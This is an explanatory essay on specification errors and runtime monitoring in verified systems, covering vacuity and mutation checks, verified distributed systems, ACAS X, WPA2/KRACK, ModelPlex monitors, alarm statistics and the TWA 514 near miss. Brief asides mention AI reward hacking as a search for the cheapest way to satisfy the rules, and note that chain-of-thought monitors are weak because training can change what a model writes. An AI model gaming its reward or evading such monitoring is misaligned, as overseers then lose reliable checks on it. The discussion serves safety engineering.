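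To detect a vacuous pass, engineers change part of the rule and run the proof again. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* explains that if the system still satisfies the altered rule, the altered part played no role in the pass. For example, if the design still passes when engineers replace "full braking follows" with "the doors open", the original result showed nothing about braking.

Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of the rules for a new hardware design passed vacuously in the first verification runs. They wrote that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rules or the model of the surroundings. The 20% is a rough figure from one company, for runs made before engineers had corrected much. Researchers have since proposed several other definitions of vacuity. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues point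 out in *Vacuity in practice* that users do not regard every detected case as a problem, and may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

In a mutation check, the engineers deliberately break the design and see whether any rule fails. If none does, the rules may be too weak. Suppose the braking company has corrected its traffic model and now inserts a two-second delay before the brakes engage. All four rules still hold, because rule 1 requires braking to follow but sets no deadline. A car with less than 1.5 seconds to spare will have hit the lorry by then, so the company adds a deadline of 0.2 seconds.

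A mutated design that passes may have behaviour that belongs to both P, the permitted behaviours, and H, the harmful ones. Many changes are harmless, however. A solver can show that the rules permit a delay, but a person has to recognise that the delay is dangerous.

### Bugs in systems with proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, are research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The team read the code, tested it with lost and duplicated messages, and found no errors in the protocols the servers use to coordinate, despite searching for more than eight months. In a one-year sample of bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs, 12 concerned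 protocols.

They found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven involved the layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. Verdi's developers, for instance, had assumed that a server would always receive a client's request in one piece, so the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. The code at these boundaries was typically only a few hundred lines long, so a team with little time for testing should probably start there.

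One of the two specification bugs was a check that could never fail. Chapar is supposed to ensure that anyone who sees the effect of an action can also see its cause. In an example program, one user uploads a photo and then posts that it is uploaded. A second user's program waits until the post is visible and should then check that the photo is there. Instead, it checked for the post, which was already certain to be there. A vacuity check is designed to expose this kind of mistake.

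Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the other bug by mutation. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so IronFleet has code that recognises a repeated request and ignores it. The team disabled that code by changing seven lines, and IronFleet still passed verification. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one instruction to the counter could leave it at any value. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not cover duplicates, and they added a comment to the code saying so. A programmer who relied on the proof without knowing that definition could have written a payment system that charges people twice.

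The team then built a tool that makes such changes at random. It was tested on three IronFleet functions, and disabling the protection against duplicates while still passing verification took an average of 18 attempts for the first, 377 for the second and 8,015 for the third. The search can take many attempts without a person to guide it, because several changes have to match before the broken version passes.

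Verification tools can fail too. IronFleet's build tool reported success whenever the underlying prover crashed, so it accepted programs that contained plainly false statements. Developers can guard against this with little effort by occasionally giving the tool a false statement and confirming that it rejects it. The study covered only three prototypes and 16 bugs, too few to show how often proved systems have such faults. It found that the proofs worked where they applied, and that the remaining errors were in what the developers had assumed or left out.

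### Looking for the cheapest way to satisfy the rules

A mutation check starts from a sensible design and damages it. A team can also give a strong solver the rules alone and ask for the cheapest behaviour b that satisfies them:

minimise cost(b), subject to b ∈ P

For the braking system, the cheapest answer is to leave out the sensor. With no measurement, rule 4 applies all the time, so the car shows a permanent warning and never brakes. All four rules hold. The engineers had meant rule 4 for occasional dirt on the sensor, but they had not limited how often it could apply. A human designer would never propose such a car, which is why a review by human designers can miss the gap. (Developers who train an AI system on a reward run a similar search, and reward hacking is one result.)

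Mathematicians have met the same problem with AI provers, programs that look for proofs in a language that a computer can check. In 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used a language model to translate many mathematics problems into such a language for its DeepSeek-Prover system. Some translations were wrong, including one with the false assumption that every complex number squared equals −1. Anything follows from that assumption, so a proof of the translated problem is worthless. DeepSeek's researchers therefore asked the prover to derive a contradiction from each problem's assumptions, and discarded the problem if the prover succeeded. This consistency check also catches theorems that are true only vacuously.

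A trivial proof can also expose an error that people have overlooked for years. Erdős problem 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Paul Erdős posed it in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. In late 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, and within hours it had proved the version without the condition. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that this version follows from a known result, and that nobody had noticed until Aristotle solved it. The harder version in the other paper was still open. Comparing the formal statement with Erdős's wording would not have revealed the missing condition, because Erdős himself had left it out.

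An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a reason to reread the statement. If a solver finds no trivial way to satisfy the rules, that is much weaker evidence that the statement is right, because the solver may not be strong enough to find one that exists.

Checking the specification becomes more important as better AI provers make proofs easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software development. He notes that mistakes in AI-written proofs do little harm because a small program rejects any invalid step. But that program can't check whether the proven statement is the one people cared about, so the hard part becomes writing the specification.

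Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years, so making proofs much less work would be a large change. But a proof would still guarantee only the exact statement proved. Suppose an AI proves that test programs built from a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they run as a single thread, doing one thing at a time. The proof covers far more inputs than ordinary testing could, but it does not cover larger inputs, programs with several threads, or uses of the library that the test programs leave out. Anyone relying on it has to check that their own use stays within those limits.

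### Unsafe advice in ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the FAA began developing to succeed TCAS. When another aircraft comes too close, it gives the pilot an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet a minute" or "do not climb". It takes these instructions from a table that is far too large for anyone to read through. A computer produced the table by minimising the estimated probability of a collision while limiting unnecessary alerts to pilots.

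Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the developers to compare the table with a proof. They counted two aircraft as nearly colliding if they were within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each instruction, they worked out a "safe region", a set of positions and speeds from which following the instruction avoids a near collision. They then used a theorem prover to show that, from inside the region, the following holds at every later moment:

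|r| > 500 ft or |h| > 100 ft

where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft and h is the vertical distance. Because of this proof, they didn't have to simulate every possible flight. They could check each entry in the table with simple arithmetic.

They checked all 648,591,384,375 points where the table stores scores. Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points), where the table's instruction was outside its safe region although another instruction would have been inside. In one case, an aircraft climbing towards a descending one would have passed it safely, but the table's instruction was "do not climb". If the pilot obeyed at once and levelled off, the two aircraft would nearly collide about 20 seconds later. The developers traced this mainly to a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and began to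 improve it before the system entered service.

Most of the 15.2 billion cases were probably less serious. Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the pilot would follow one instruction for ever, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second. When they ran many of the counterexamples through the full system, a later instruction resolved many of them, but not all. In a follow-up, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore looked for points at which no later instruction could guarantee safety but a different first instruction could have. They found between 32 million and 899 million such points, depending on how quickly and sharply pilots reacted. Even these are not all dangerous, because the conditions they proved are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

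The ACAS X team had independently discovered the main fault, the "do not climb" behaviour, in simulations. The analysis added a check of every stored point and a large supply of difficult encounters for further testing.

Jeannin and colleagues' result also depended on the assumptions that the system knew both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly and that the other aircraft flew in a straight line. Their guarantee did not cover positions between the stored points, where ACAS X calculates its scores from neighbouring entries. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes the straight-flight assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre independently and, perhaps out of confusion, make matters worse. Because the earlier researchers could state this assumption precisely, later ones knew what to remove.

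### What the Wi-Fi proofs left out

The WPA2 protocol has protected most Wi-Fi connections since the mid-2000s. When a phone joins a network, the phone and the router exchange four messages, known as the handshake, to agree on a secret key. They then encrypt their traffic with that key. Each encrypted message also uses a number that must never repeat with the same key, because a repeat may allow an attacker to read the messages.

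Researchers had proved both halves of this design secure. The cryptographer Matthew Green recounts in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that a 2005 analysis showed the handshake produces a secret key, even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure provided the numbers never repeat. In simplified form, the two results were:

handshake ⊢ the key is secret

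the key is secret, no number repeats ⊢ the messages are secret

The handshake proof establishes only one of the two assumptions that the encryption proof relies on. Nobody had proved the other, that the numbers never repeat.

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described KRACK, an attack on the Wi-Fi handshake that makes a device reinstall a key it is already using, which resets its packet counter to the starting value. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the handshake had appeared secure for over a decade, apart from attacks that guess the password. He found the flaw while rereading code he had already inspected many times, when he noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

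KRACK did not refute either proof. The key stayed secret throughout, as the 2005 analysis had concluded. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a commentary by the formal verification company Galois, makes this point and adds that the proofs deliberately did not cover the behaviour in question. Galois has a commercial interest in defending proofs, but it also blames researchers who write "we have proved this protocol secure" when they have proved something narrower. Readers who believe the broader claim have no reason to examine what the proof left out.

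Repairing the protocol without a better model proved difficult. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures, and the IEEE, which is responsible for the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers found new attacks that got around both. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. They treated working out a key and installing it as separate events, and allowed an attacker to exploit a repeated number. The model reproduced KRACK when it left out the countermeasures, and they proved that the keys remain secret when certain later countermeasures are included.

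The missing assumption was hard to spot because the standard runs to more than three thousand pages, and features that seemed irrelevant to security, such as a power-saving sleep mode, turned out to affect the numbers. It looks obvious once someone has written the two proofs side by side. Galois suggests using existing proofs to decide where to look next. For WPA2, that would have meant listing every assumption in the encryption proof and asking which part of the protocol guaranteed it.

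### Turning an omission into an assumption

The braking rules have a similar gap. Suppose the car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 metres a second. The time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds at a distance of 30 metres, and the car travels up to 4 metres more before the brakes engage. On a dry road, where the brakes might slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it then needs

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

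to stop, which leaves 1 metre to spare. On snow, where a might be 2, it needs 100 metres. If the engineers put only the dry-road figure in their model, the rules can pass all four checks, and a solver can correctly prove that the car stops in time at that speed.

The engineers will learn more if they leave *a* as an unknown and ask which values make the proof work. With 26 metres available, *a* must be at least 400 / 52, or about 7.7. The engineers can add this exact assumption to their record, and the car can check it against the actual grip of the road while driving. Jeannin and colleagues similarly kept such quantities as symbols in ACAS X's safe regions so that they could repeat the comparison with a different pilot delay without redoing the proof.

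They get this result only if they treat grip as a variable. A solver can find contradictions, gaps and extreme cases among the quantities in a model, often better than people can, but it will not add a quantity the engineers left out. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports the same limit in software built on Raft, the protocol Verdi implements: the formal specification is rarely complete, and real systems are only as sound as their programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells testing, so it has a reason to emphasise this, but Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in Verdi itself.

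## Monitoring whether the world still fits the model

A proof that a car will stop in time applies only while the road gives as much grip as the engineers assumed. The engineers cannot confirm this before the journey, but a monitor in the car can check it along the way by comparing the model's predictions with sensor readings and raising an alarm when they do not match. Monitoring can expose false assumptions that analysis alone cannot, but the alarm is useful only if there is still time to act.

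### From a proof to a monitor

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) present a method of the same name that checks whether a running system still behaves like the model that engineers proved safe. Monitoring the safety condition itself would be simplest, but the alarm would come too late. In their example of a water tank that must not overflow, the tank has already overflowed by the time a sensor finds water above the rim.

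The proof has the form

A → [(controller; physics)*] S

where A is the starting condition and S is the safety condition. The star means that the controller and the physics take turns any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". In words, if the system starts in a state that satisfies A, every run of the model leaves it in a state that satisfies S.

In the tank model, the controller chooses a flow f in litres per second, which is positive for filling and negative for draining. The flow has to stay within these limits:

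−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε

Here x is the amount of water in the tank, m is the most it can hold, and ε is the longest time between decisions. The upper limit prevents the controller from adding more water than the tank can take before the next decision. In the model, the tank holds x + ft litres after t seconds.

Because the proof covers every run of the model, the monitor only has to check that the model allows each observed step. Suppose a 10-litre tank holds 9 litres and the controller makes a decision every second. If it chooses a flow of 0.5 litres per second, the next reading should be 9.5 litres. A reading of 9.9 litres fails the check, even though the tank hasn't overflowed. The valve may be letting in too much water.

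Mitsch and Platzer derive this check by giving a theorem prover a statement it cannot prove, that the model can get from any reading to any other. The prover simplifies the statement to arithmetic conditions on the two readings, which become the monitor. The prover does the difficult reasoning in advance, so the onboard computer only has to put numbers into inequalities. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* covers later work that extends the proofs to the program the machine runs.

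ModelPlex produces three monitors. The model monitor compares successive readings, as in the tank example. The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves or motors, and replaces a forbidden command with a fallback that the proof covers. The prediction monitor checks whether a command could lead to danger before the next decision if the physics departs from the model by up to a stated amount.

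### What the theorem guarantees

Let ν₀, ν₁, …, νₙ be the states that the sensors report, in order. Mitsch and Platzer prove that νₙ satisfies S if the model has a valid safety proof, ν₀ satisfies the starting condition, and every pair (νᵢ, νᵢ₊₁) passes the model monitor. This holds because each pair that passes is a step the model could have taken, so the steps together form a run of the model, and the proof covers every run.

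The theorem also needs accurate readings and a monitor that covers every variable the safety argument depends on. Irrelevant variables, such as the water's temperature, can change freely.

The guarantee is weaker after an alarm. If a command caused the alarm, the fallback can replace the command before it takes effect, but a departure in the physics shows up only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer proved a recovery theorem for this case in a 2018 paper, but it assumes that the fallback takes over at the last state that still fitted the model, and a real car cannot go back to that state. The prediction monitor is meant to cover this gap. It can do so only if engineers know how far the physics might depart from the model, because no monitor can guarantee safety if the departure could be of any size.

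The monitor also doesn't check whether S was the right condition. In his lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, Platzer lists what a monitor can do about each part of the formula. If A is measurable and false, the system stays off. The monitor can override a bad command and respond to unexpected physics with the best available fallback. For S it is too late, and Platzer warns that a proof may give the "right answer to wrong question". If the real danger is that the tank runs dry, a monitor derived from a proof about overflowing can pass every step while the tank empties.

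### A car with weaker brakes than its model

Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle at v = 20 m/s. Its model assumes that the brakes slow it by at least b = 6 m/s² and that it accelerates by at most a = 2 m/s². The controller makes a decision every ε = 0.1 seconds. How far from the obstacle must the car be for the controller to put off braking until the next decision?

In the worst case, the car accelerates for the whole of the next cycle. It travels

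vε + aε²/2 = 2 + 0.01 = 2.01 metres

and reaches a speed of v + aε = 20.2 m/s. It then brakes. A car that slows steadily from speed u takes u/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of u/2, so it travels u²/2b:

20.2² / (2 × 6) = 34.0 metres

Together these give the distance the model requires:

D = vε + aε²/2 + (v + aε)² / 2b ≈ 36 metres

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 3 m/s². The same formula gives 2.01 + 68.0, or about 70 metres. The controller still relies on the old figure and starts braking at 36 metres. When the car reaches the obstacle, the square of its speed is

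20² − 2 × 3 × 36 = 184

so it hits the obstacle at about 13.6 m/s, or 49 kilometres an hour.

A model monitor would detect the problem quickly. After half a second of braking, the car should have slowed to 17 m/s, but it is still going 18.5 m/s. By then it has travelled 9.6 metres and has about 26 left, but it needs another 57 to stop. The alarm is correct but doesn't help, because the only fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing.

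The monitor could not have raised the alarm earlier, because the readings contained no information about the brakes until the car used them. The car therefore has to test its braking assumption before relying on it. If it brakes for half a second at 100 metres, it finds the same mismatch with about 90 metres left. The controller can then replace 6 with 3 in the formula, which gives a required distance of about 60 metres at the lower speed, so the car can stop safely.

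The choice of 100 metres also rests on an assumption. A car that brakes continuously from 20 m/s can stop within 100 metres only if its brakes slow it by at least 20² / (2 × 100) = 2 m/s². On ice, even the early test would come too late. The road may also be dry where the car tests its brakes and icy 50 metres further on. Engineers could avoid the test by designing for the weakest braking they think possible. If they assumed 3 m/s², the car would always start braking by 70 metres, which would make it slower in ordinary traffic and still leave it unprotected if the true figure were 2 m/s².

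### Imperfect sensors and gaps between readings

Real sensors are never exact, so a monitor that requires readings to match the model exactly would raise alarms constantly. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, assume that each reading is within a known distance Δ of the true value. Their monitor checks whether any possible true values within Δ of two consecutive readings would fit the model.

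This tolerance can hide a gradual drift. Suppose the car's speed readings may be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s either way. In each 0.1-second cycle, the model predicts that braking will reduce the speed by 0.6 m/s, but the speed actually falls by only 0.3. Errors in two readings could explain a difference of up to 0.4, so a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings may never raise an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer show that after n steps the accumulated drift can reach 2Δ(n + 1), where Δ is the maximum error in a reading. After five steps, or half a second, that is 2.4 m/s, well above the 1.5 m/s by which the car's speed then exceeds the model's prediction.

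In their solution, the monitor keeps the range of true values that fit all the readings so far and narrows it with each new one. In the car example, the difference grows to 0.9 m/s after three cycles. Sensor errors can account for at most 0.4 m/s of that, so the alarm sounds within 0.3 seconds. The controller must also choose commands that are safe for every true value in the range. All of this assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than Δ, and that assumption should be recorded too.

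Something dangerous can also happen between two readings. *Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems* (Waga, André and Hasuo, 2021) considers two vehicles driving close together that report their positions to a server every ten seconds. They are apart at each report, but they might have touched in between. The monitor narrows down the possibilities with a "bounding model", a deliberately loose description of how the vehicles can move, such as a range of possible speeds. For the first ten seconds, the vehicles' possible paths stay apart, which proves that they did not touch. In the next ten seconds the possible paths overlap, so the monitor raises an alarm, although the vehicles may not have touched.

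If the monitor raised no alarm, the vehicles were safe, provided the bounding model includes everything they can do. A looser model causes more false alarms, but one that is too tight may void the guarantee without the engineer noticing.

### Monitoring assumptions one by one

Often there is no complete model to monitor, only a list of assumptions. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) verifies a simulated delivery robot on the assumption that no obstacle moves faster than 0.2, in the simulation's units. The robot brakes when its distance from an obstacle falls to the sum of its braking distance, the distance the obstacle could travel while the robot brakes, and a margin. If an obstacle moves at 0.25, the robot may brake too late. A monitor compares the obstacle's observed speed with 0.2 and puts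 the robot into a safe state if the speed is higher. This works better than monitoring the car's brakes because the robot can measure an obstacle's speed before it has to rely on the assumption.

Rushby recommends taking the monitored assumptions from the safety case, where the argument already shows what depends on each. A failed assumption does not always mean danger, since the system may not be relying on it at that moment, so the response could range from a log entry to an immediate repair. Knight, Rowanhill and Xiang (2015), in *A Safety Condition Monitoring System*, describe a similar monitoring system, with a response tailored to each assumption. Their system also monitors assumptions about how the safety-critical system was developed, which can fail long before that system runs.

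Many assumptions cannot be observed directly, so a monitor can only estimate the probability that they hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines several such estimates into one. If a safety proof needs two independent assumptions and the monitors give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Averaging would be a mistake because estimates of 1.0 and 0.1 average to 0.55, although the probability that both assumptions hold is only 0.1.

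The combined figure is about the assumptions, but what people want to know is whether the system will be safe. Ruchkin and colleagues connect the two with a pair of bounds. Let e₁ be the most probable that safety can be when the real system does something outside the model, and let e₂ be the same limit for behaviour that is inside the model but breaks the assumptions. Then

P(safe outcome | assumptions violated) ≤ e₁ + e₂

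This bound limits the chance of a safe outcome, not an unsafe one, after an assumption fails. If e₁ is 0.05 and e₂ is 0.10, at most 15% of such runs end safely. A low bound makes the monitor informative, because a violated assumption then nearly always means danger. If the assumptions are stricter than they need to be, e₂ is large and many alarms will be false. If the combined confidence differs from the true probability that the assumptions hold by e₃ on average, it differs from the true probability of safety by at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃ on average.

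Tests of the method used a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. For the car, the product of the two estimates ranked a safe case above an unsafe one 78% of the time, compared with 70% and 67% for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the figure was 82%, barely better than the stronger monitor's 80%. Each study had only two assumptions, so the results give little evidence of how the method would perform on a safety case with hundreds.

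Independence matters most where a system has a backup. Suppose safety needs at least one of two sensors to work, and each works with probability 0.9. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. If they always fail together, for example because the same mud covers both, that chance is only 0.9, and the risk of losing both is ten times the calculated value.

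### Failure rates and repeated looks

Safety cases often rely on failure rates taken from handbooks. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, propose checking these rates against those observed in operation. They work out how far each component's failure rate could rise before the system missed its safety target, and record that limit in a "contract" linked to the relevant part of the safety case. If the observed rate reaches the limit, engineers have to revisit that part.

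One example is a driverless warehouse vehicle that has to detect people in its path. The assumed rate of dangerous failures in its control system is 4 × 10⁻¹³ per hour, and the limit is 3.41 × 10⁻¹² per hour. A thousand vehicles running continuously for ten years would accumulate about 88 million hours. At the limit, they would average 0.0003 dangerous failures in that time. A single failure would therefore be strong evidence against the assumption, but seeing none would show very little, because even a rate a thousand times the limit would have about a three-in-four chance of producing none.

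Monitoring is more informative when faults are common enough to count. Suppose the assumed rate predicts two faults in a quarter and the team sees six. If faults occur independently at the assumed rate, the probability of seeing six or more is

1 − e⁻² (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7%. This is not the probability that the assumption is true. It means that a true assumption would rarely produce so many faults, which is a good reason to investigate.

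The figure holds for one look at one component. A team that applies the same test every quarter for five years has 20 chances of a false alarm, and the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.017)²⁰ ≈ 0.28

A team that watches 100 independent components has about an 80% chance of a false alarm in a single quarter. Jaradat and Punnekkat's algorithm continuously compares the observed rate with the limit and does not correct for this risk. One early failure can push the observed rate over the limit and break a contract simply because little time has passed.

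The simplest correction is to divide the risk of a false alarm among the tests. To keep the total at 5% over 20 quarters, each test can have a risk of only 0.25%, so the team would need to see eight faults in a quarter instead of six to raise an alarm. This method requires deciding the number of tests in advance, and it doesn't account for evidence that builds up slowly over several quarters.

Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, allow a team to look as often as it likes. The team chooses a worse rate that it would want to detect, such as three times the assumed one. It then tracks how much better the worse rate explains the data. If the assumed rate predicts μ faults so far and the team has seen n, the ratio of the two probabilities is

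L = 3ⁿ e^(−2μ)

Each fault triples L, and time without faults shrinks it. If the assumed rate is correct, the expected value of L is always 1, so the probability that L ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check L after every fault, raise the alarm when it reaches 20, and keep the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5% for as long as the system runs.

With two faults expected and six seen, L is 3⁶ × e⁻⁴, or about 13, which is too low to set off the alarm. A seventh fault soon afterwards would raise it to about 40 and set off the alarm. In this example, protecting against repeated looks therefore means waiting for one more fault, which may be a serious drawback if each fault can injure someone. The test is also designed to detect a tripled fault rate. If the true rate is only one and a half times the assumed one, L tends to shrink, and the alarm may never sound. If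 one cause produces several faults at once, the calculation no longer holds, although the cluster is still worth investigating.

### Anomalies that the model does not name

These monitors all check something that somebody wrote down, whereas anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behaviour without a list of what could go wrong. Rushby suggests it for cases like the Boeing 777 incident near Perth, where the restart algorithm assumed at most one accelerometer would be faulty. That assumption was easy to state but hard to monitor, because computers cannot always tell which components are faulty.

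The technique comes from computer security, where a program that suddenly behaves differently may have a virus. Security tools often derive a model of normal behaviour from the program's code. Rushby points out that this does not work for specification errors. The program has not changed, so a model derived from its code would include the false assumption and treat its effects as normal. Rushby proposes recording how the program behaves during thorough testing, for instance which steps follow one another and which relationships between values always hold. Any departure from that behaviour in service is then either a fault or a situation that nobody tested, and both are worth recording.

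Such a broad search produces many false alarms. Suppose a detector checks each of 100 vehicles once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks. That is 144 false alarms a day, or 4,320 in a 30-day month. If the month has ten real problems and the detector catches them all, about one alarm in 430 is real. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more of the unfamiliar problems it was meant to find.

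### Choosing the threshold, the response and the deadline

The right threshold depends on the response. Let p be the probability that a problem is real, F the cost of responding to a false alarm, and M the cost of failing to respond to a real problem. Responding is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which gives

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a problem is 999 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the system should stop whenever the probability of a problem, p, is above 0.1%. Near that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 stops will be needless. People will not put up with that for long, so it may be better to use a less disruptive response, such as slowing down, when the evidence is weak and to stop fully only when it is strong. The calculation also needs estimates of p that match how often problems occur, which is why Ruchkin and colleagues use data to calibrate their monitors before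 combining them.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that use AI, notes that stopping immediately can also be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. Rushby gives an example of a response more dangerous than the supposed fault: in 1997, an Airbus A300's displays went blank when the system mistook a real roll for an error. A designer who had considered the whole aircraft would have seen that a false alarm could blank the displays during an emergency.

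The system does not always need an exact diagnosis. For a jet engine, Rushby lists only four actions: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down, or discharge the fire extinguisher. Once the evidence is good enough to choose among them, further diagnosis wastes time.

Detecting a problem, deciding on a response and carrying it out must take less time than the problem takes to cause harm. If a person has to decide, that total includes their reaction time, which can be badly misjudged, as Boeing's four-second assumption shows. Some requirements can be monitored only if they include a deadline. A monitor can never show that "The pumps will eventually move fuel" has been violated, because the pumps might still start later. It can detect a violation of "The pumps run at least once an hour", and Rushby suggests a rule of this kind for aircraft like the A340 whose engines ran out of fuel. Rules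 about the minimum fuel level in the tanks that feed the engines would also help.

### How monitors fail

Some monitors do not measure the variable that matters. The firefighting alarm that measured pressure instead of flow is one example, and Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) give another from software in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. A program calculates the distance travelled from a list of GPS positions, one on each line. Its monitor checks the values that the program reads, such as whether each latitude is between −90 and 90. If the sender stops using line breaks, one version of the program treats the whole list as a single line and reads only the first position. Every value it reads is valid, so the monitor raises no alarm while the program reports the wrong distance. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest adding the number of positions to the end of the list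 so that the monitor can detect when some are missing.

A monitor can also rely on the designer's false assumption. Suppose the car in the braking example measures its speed by how fast its wheels turn. On ice the wheels may lock, and the sensor then shows that the car has almost stopped while it is still sliding at nearly full speed. A monitor that checks only for weak braking would register extremely strong braking. The sensor measures the wheels correctly, but the designer assumed that wheel speed matches the car's speed. An independent measurement, such as radar or satellite positioning, would reveal the difference. Monitors that read an AI model's chain of thought have a related weakness, because training can change what the model writes.

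An alarm may be correct but too late, as it was for the car that started braking at 36 metres. Engineers can look for this failure in advance by supposing that each monitored assumption is false and calculating how much time would be left to respond after the alarm. If there would be none, they need an earlier test or a larger safety margin, since a more accurate sensor will not help.

Finally, people may ignore the alarm. Staff who have seen hundreds of false alarms reasonably expect the next one to be false too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that human intervention gives little protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. Sending doubtful alarms to a log reduces interruptions, but somebody has to read the log, and there may be no log if switching off a filter also switches off the logging. For alarms that do interrupt people, the team should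 decide beforehand who may stop the system without asking permission.

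## Learning from near misses in aviation and nuclear power

The Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe landed safely, but its empty tanks showed that the requirements for its fuel system were wrong. A near miss like this can refute an assumption without killing anyone, if somebody identifies the assumption and gets the specification changed. Companies in newer fields also receive such warnings, as OpenAI did in May 2026, but aviation and nuclear power have spent fifty years learning how to respond to them.

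### From an event to a changed specification

The procedure has five steps.

1. Notice the event. Somebody has to recognise that something went wrong, although nobody was hurt, and report it.
2. Name the assumption that the event refutes. "Pilot error" is not an assumption. "A pilot who is cleared to approach knows how low it is safe to fly" is one.
3. Estimate how close the event came to harm, by listing the safeguards that remained and asking how likely each was to fail.
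4. Send the report to someone with the power to change the specification, who may work for a different organisation.
5. Confirm the change. The rule, chart or training has to be different, and different in a way that would have prevented the event.

In the two best-known failures of this procedure, people completed the first steps well before the accident.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, high winds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. The Boeing 727 was level at 7,000 feet and still 44 nautical miles from the airport when a controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, an account of the crash, the captain said "eighteen hundred is the bottom", and the first officer started down. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport, at about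 1,670 feet. All 92 people on board died.

The crew's approach chart had two views. The side view showed 1,800 feet at a point six miles from the airport and nothing further out. The map view showed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the route to an intersection called Round Hill, which the aircraft had not yet reached. The captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum during the descent but decided it did not apply because he was not on that route.

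The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) traces Flight 514's descent to a misunderstanding over who was responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of the ground. The crew believed a controller would clear them for an approach only when no obstacles lay in their way, while the controller expected them to follow the altitudes on the chart. FAA witnesses explained that the flight was not a "radar arrival", so the pilots were responsible. But the FAA had never defined that term, and nobody told pilots when the responsibility passed to them. The instruction "cleared for the approach" was ambiguous, as "deploy" was on the spacecraft whose instrument cover closed when it was deployed.

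Another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies their airline as United, though the NTSB does not name it. The crew descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out and landed normally. They noticed their mistake only when they reviewed the chart afterwards, and they reported it to United. In January, the airline had begun inviting its pilots to report safety problems anonymously and had promised not to punish them.

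United investigated. Its representative contacted the FAA at the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles from the airport and would watch the flights on radar unless they were busy. The airline also asked several of its pilots to interpret the chart, and all did so correctly. It decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, then sent its own crews a notice warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own.

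That notice was accurate, and TWA's pilots needed it, but United had treated the event as a misreading by its own crew. The test with the chart supported that view, although studying a chart on the ground is very different from reading it in cloud just after receiving a clearance. The arrangement with the tower would not have removed the danger either, because Mount Weather is 25 miles out and a crew cleared at 30 miles could still have descended into it. Nobody confirmed that anything had changed, and Flight 514 still received its clearance at 44 miles.

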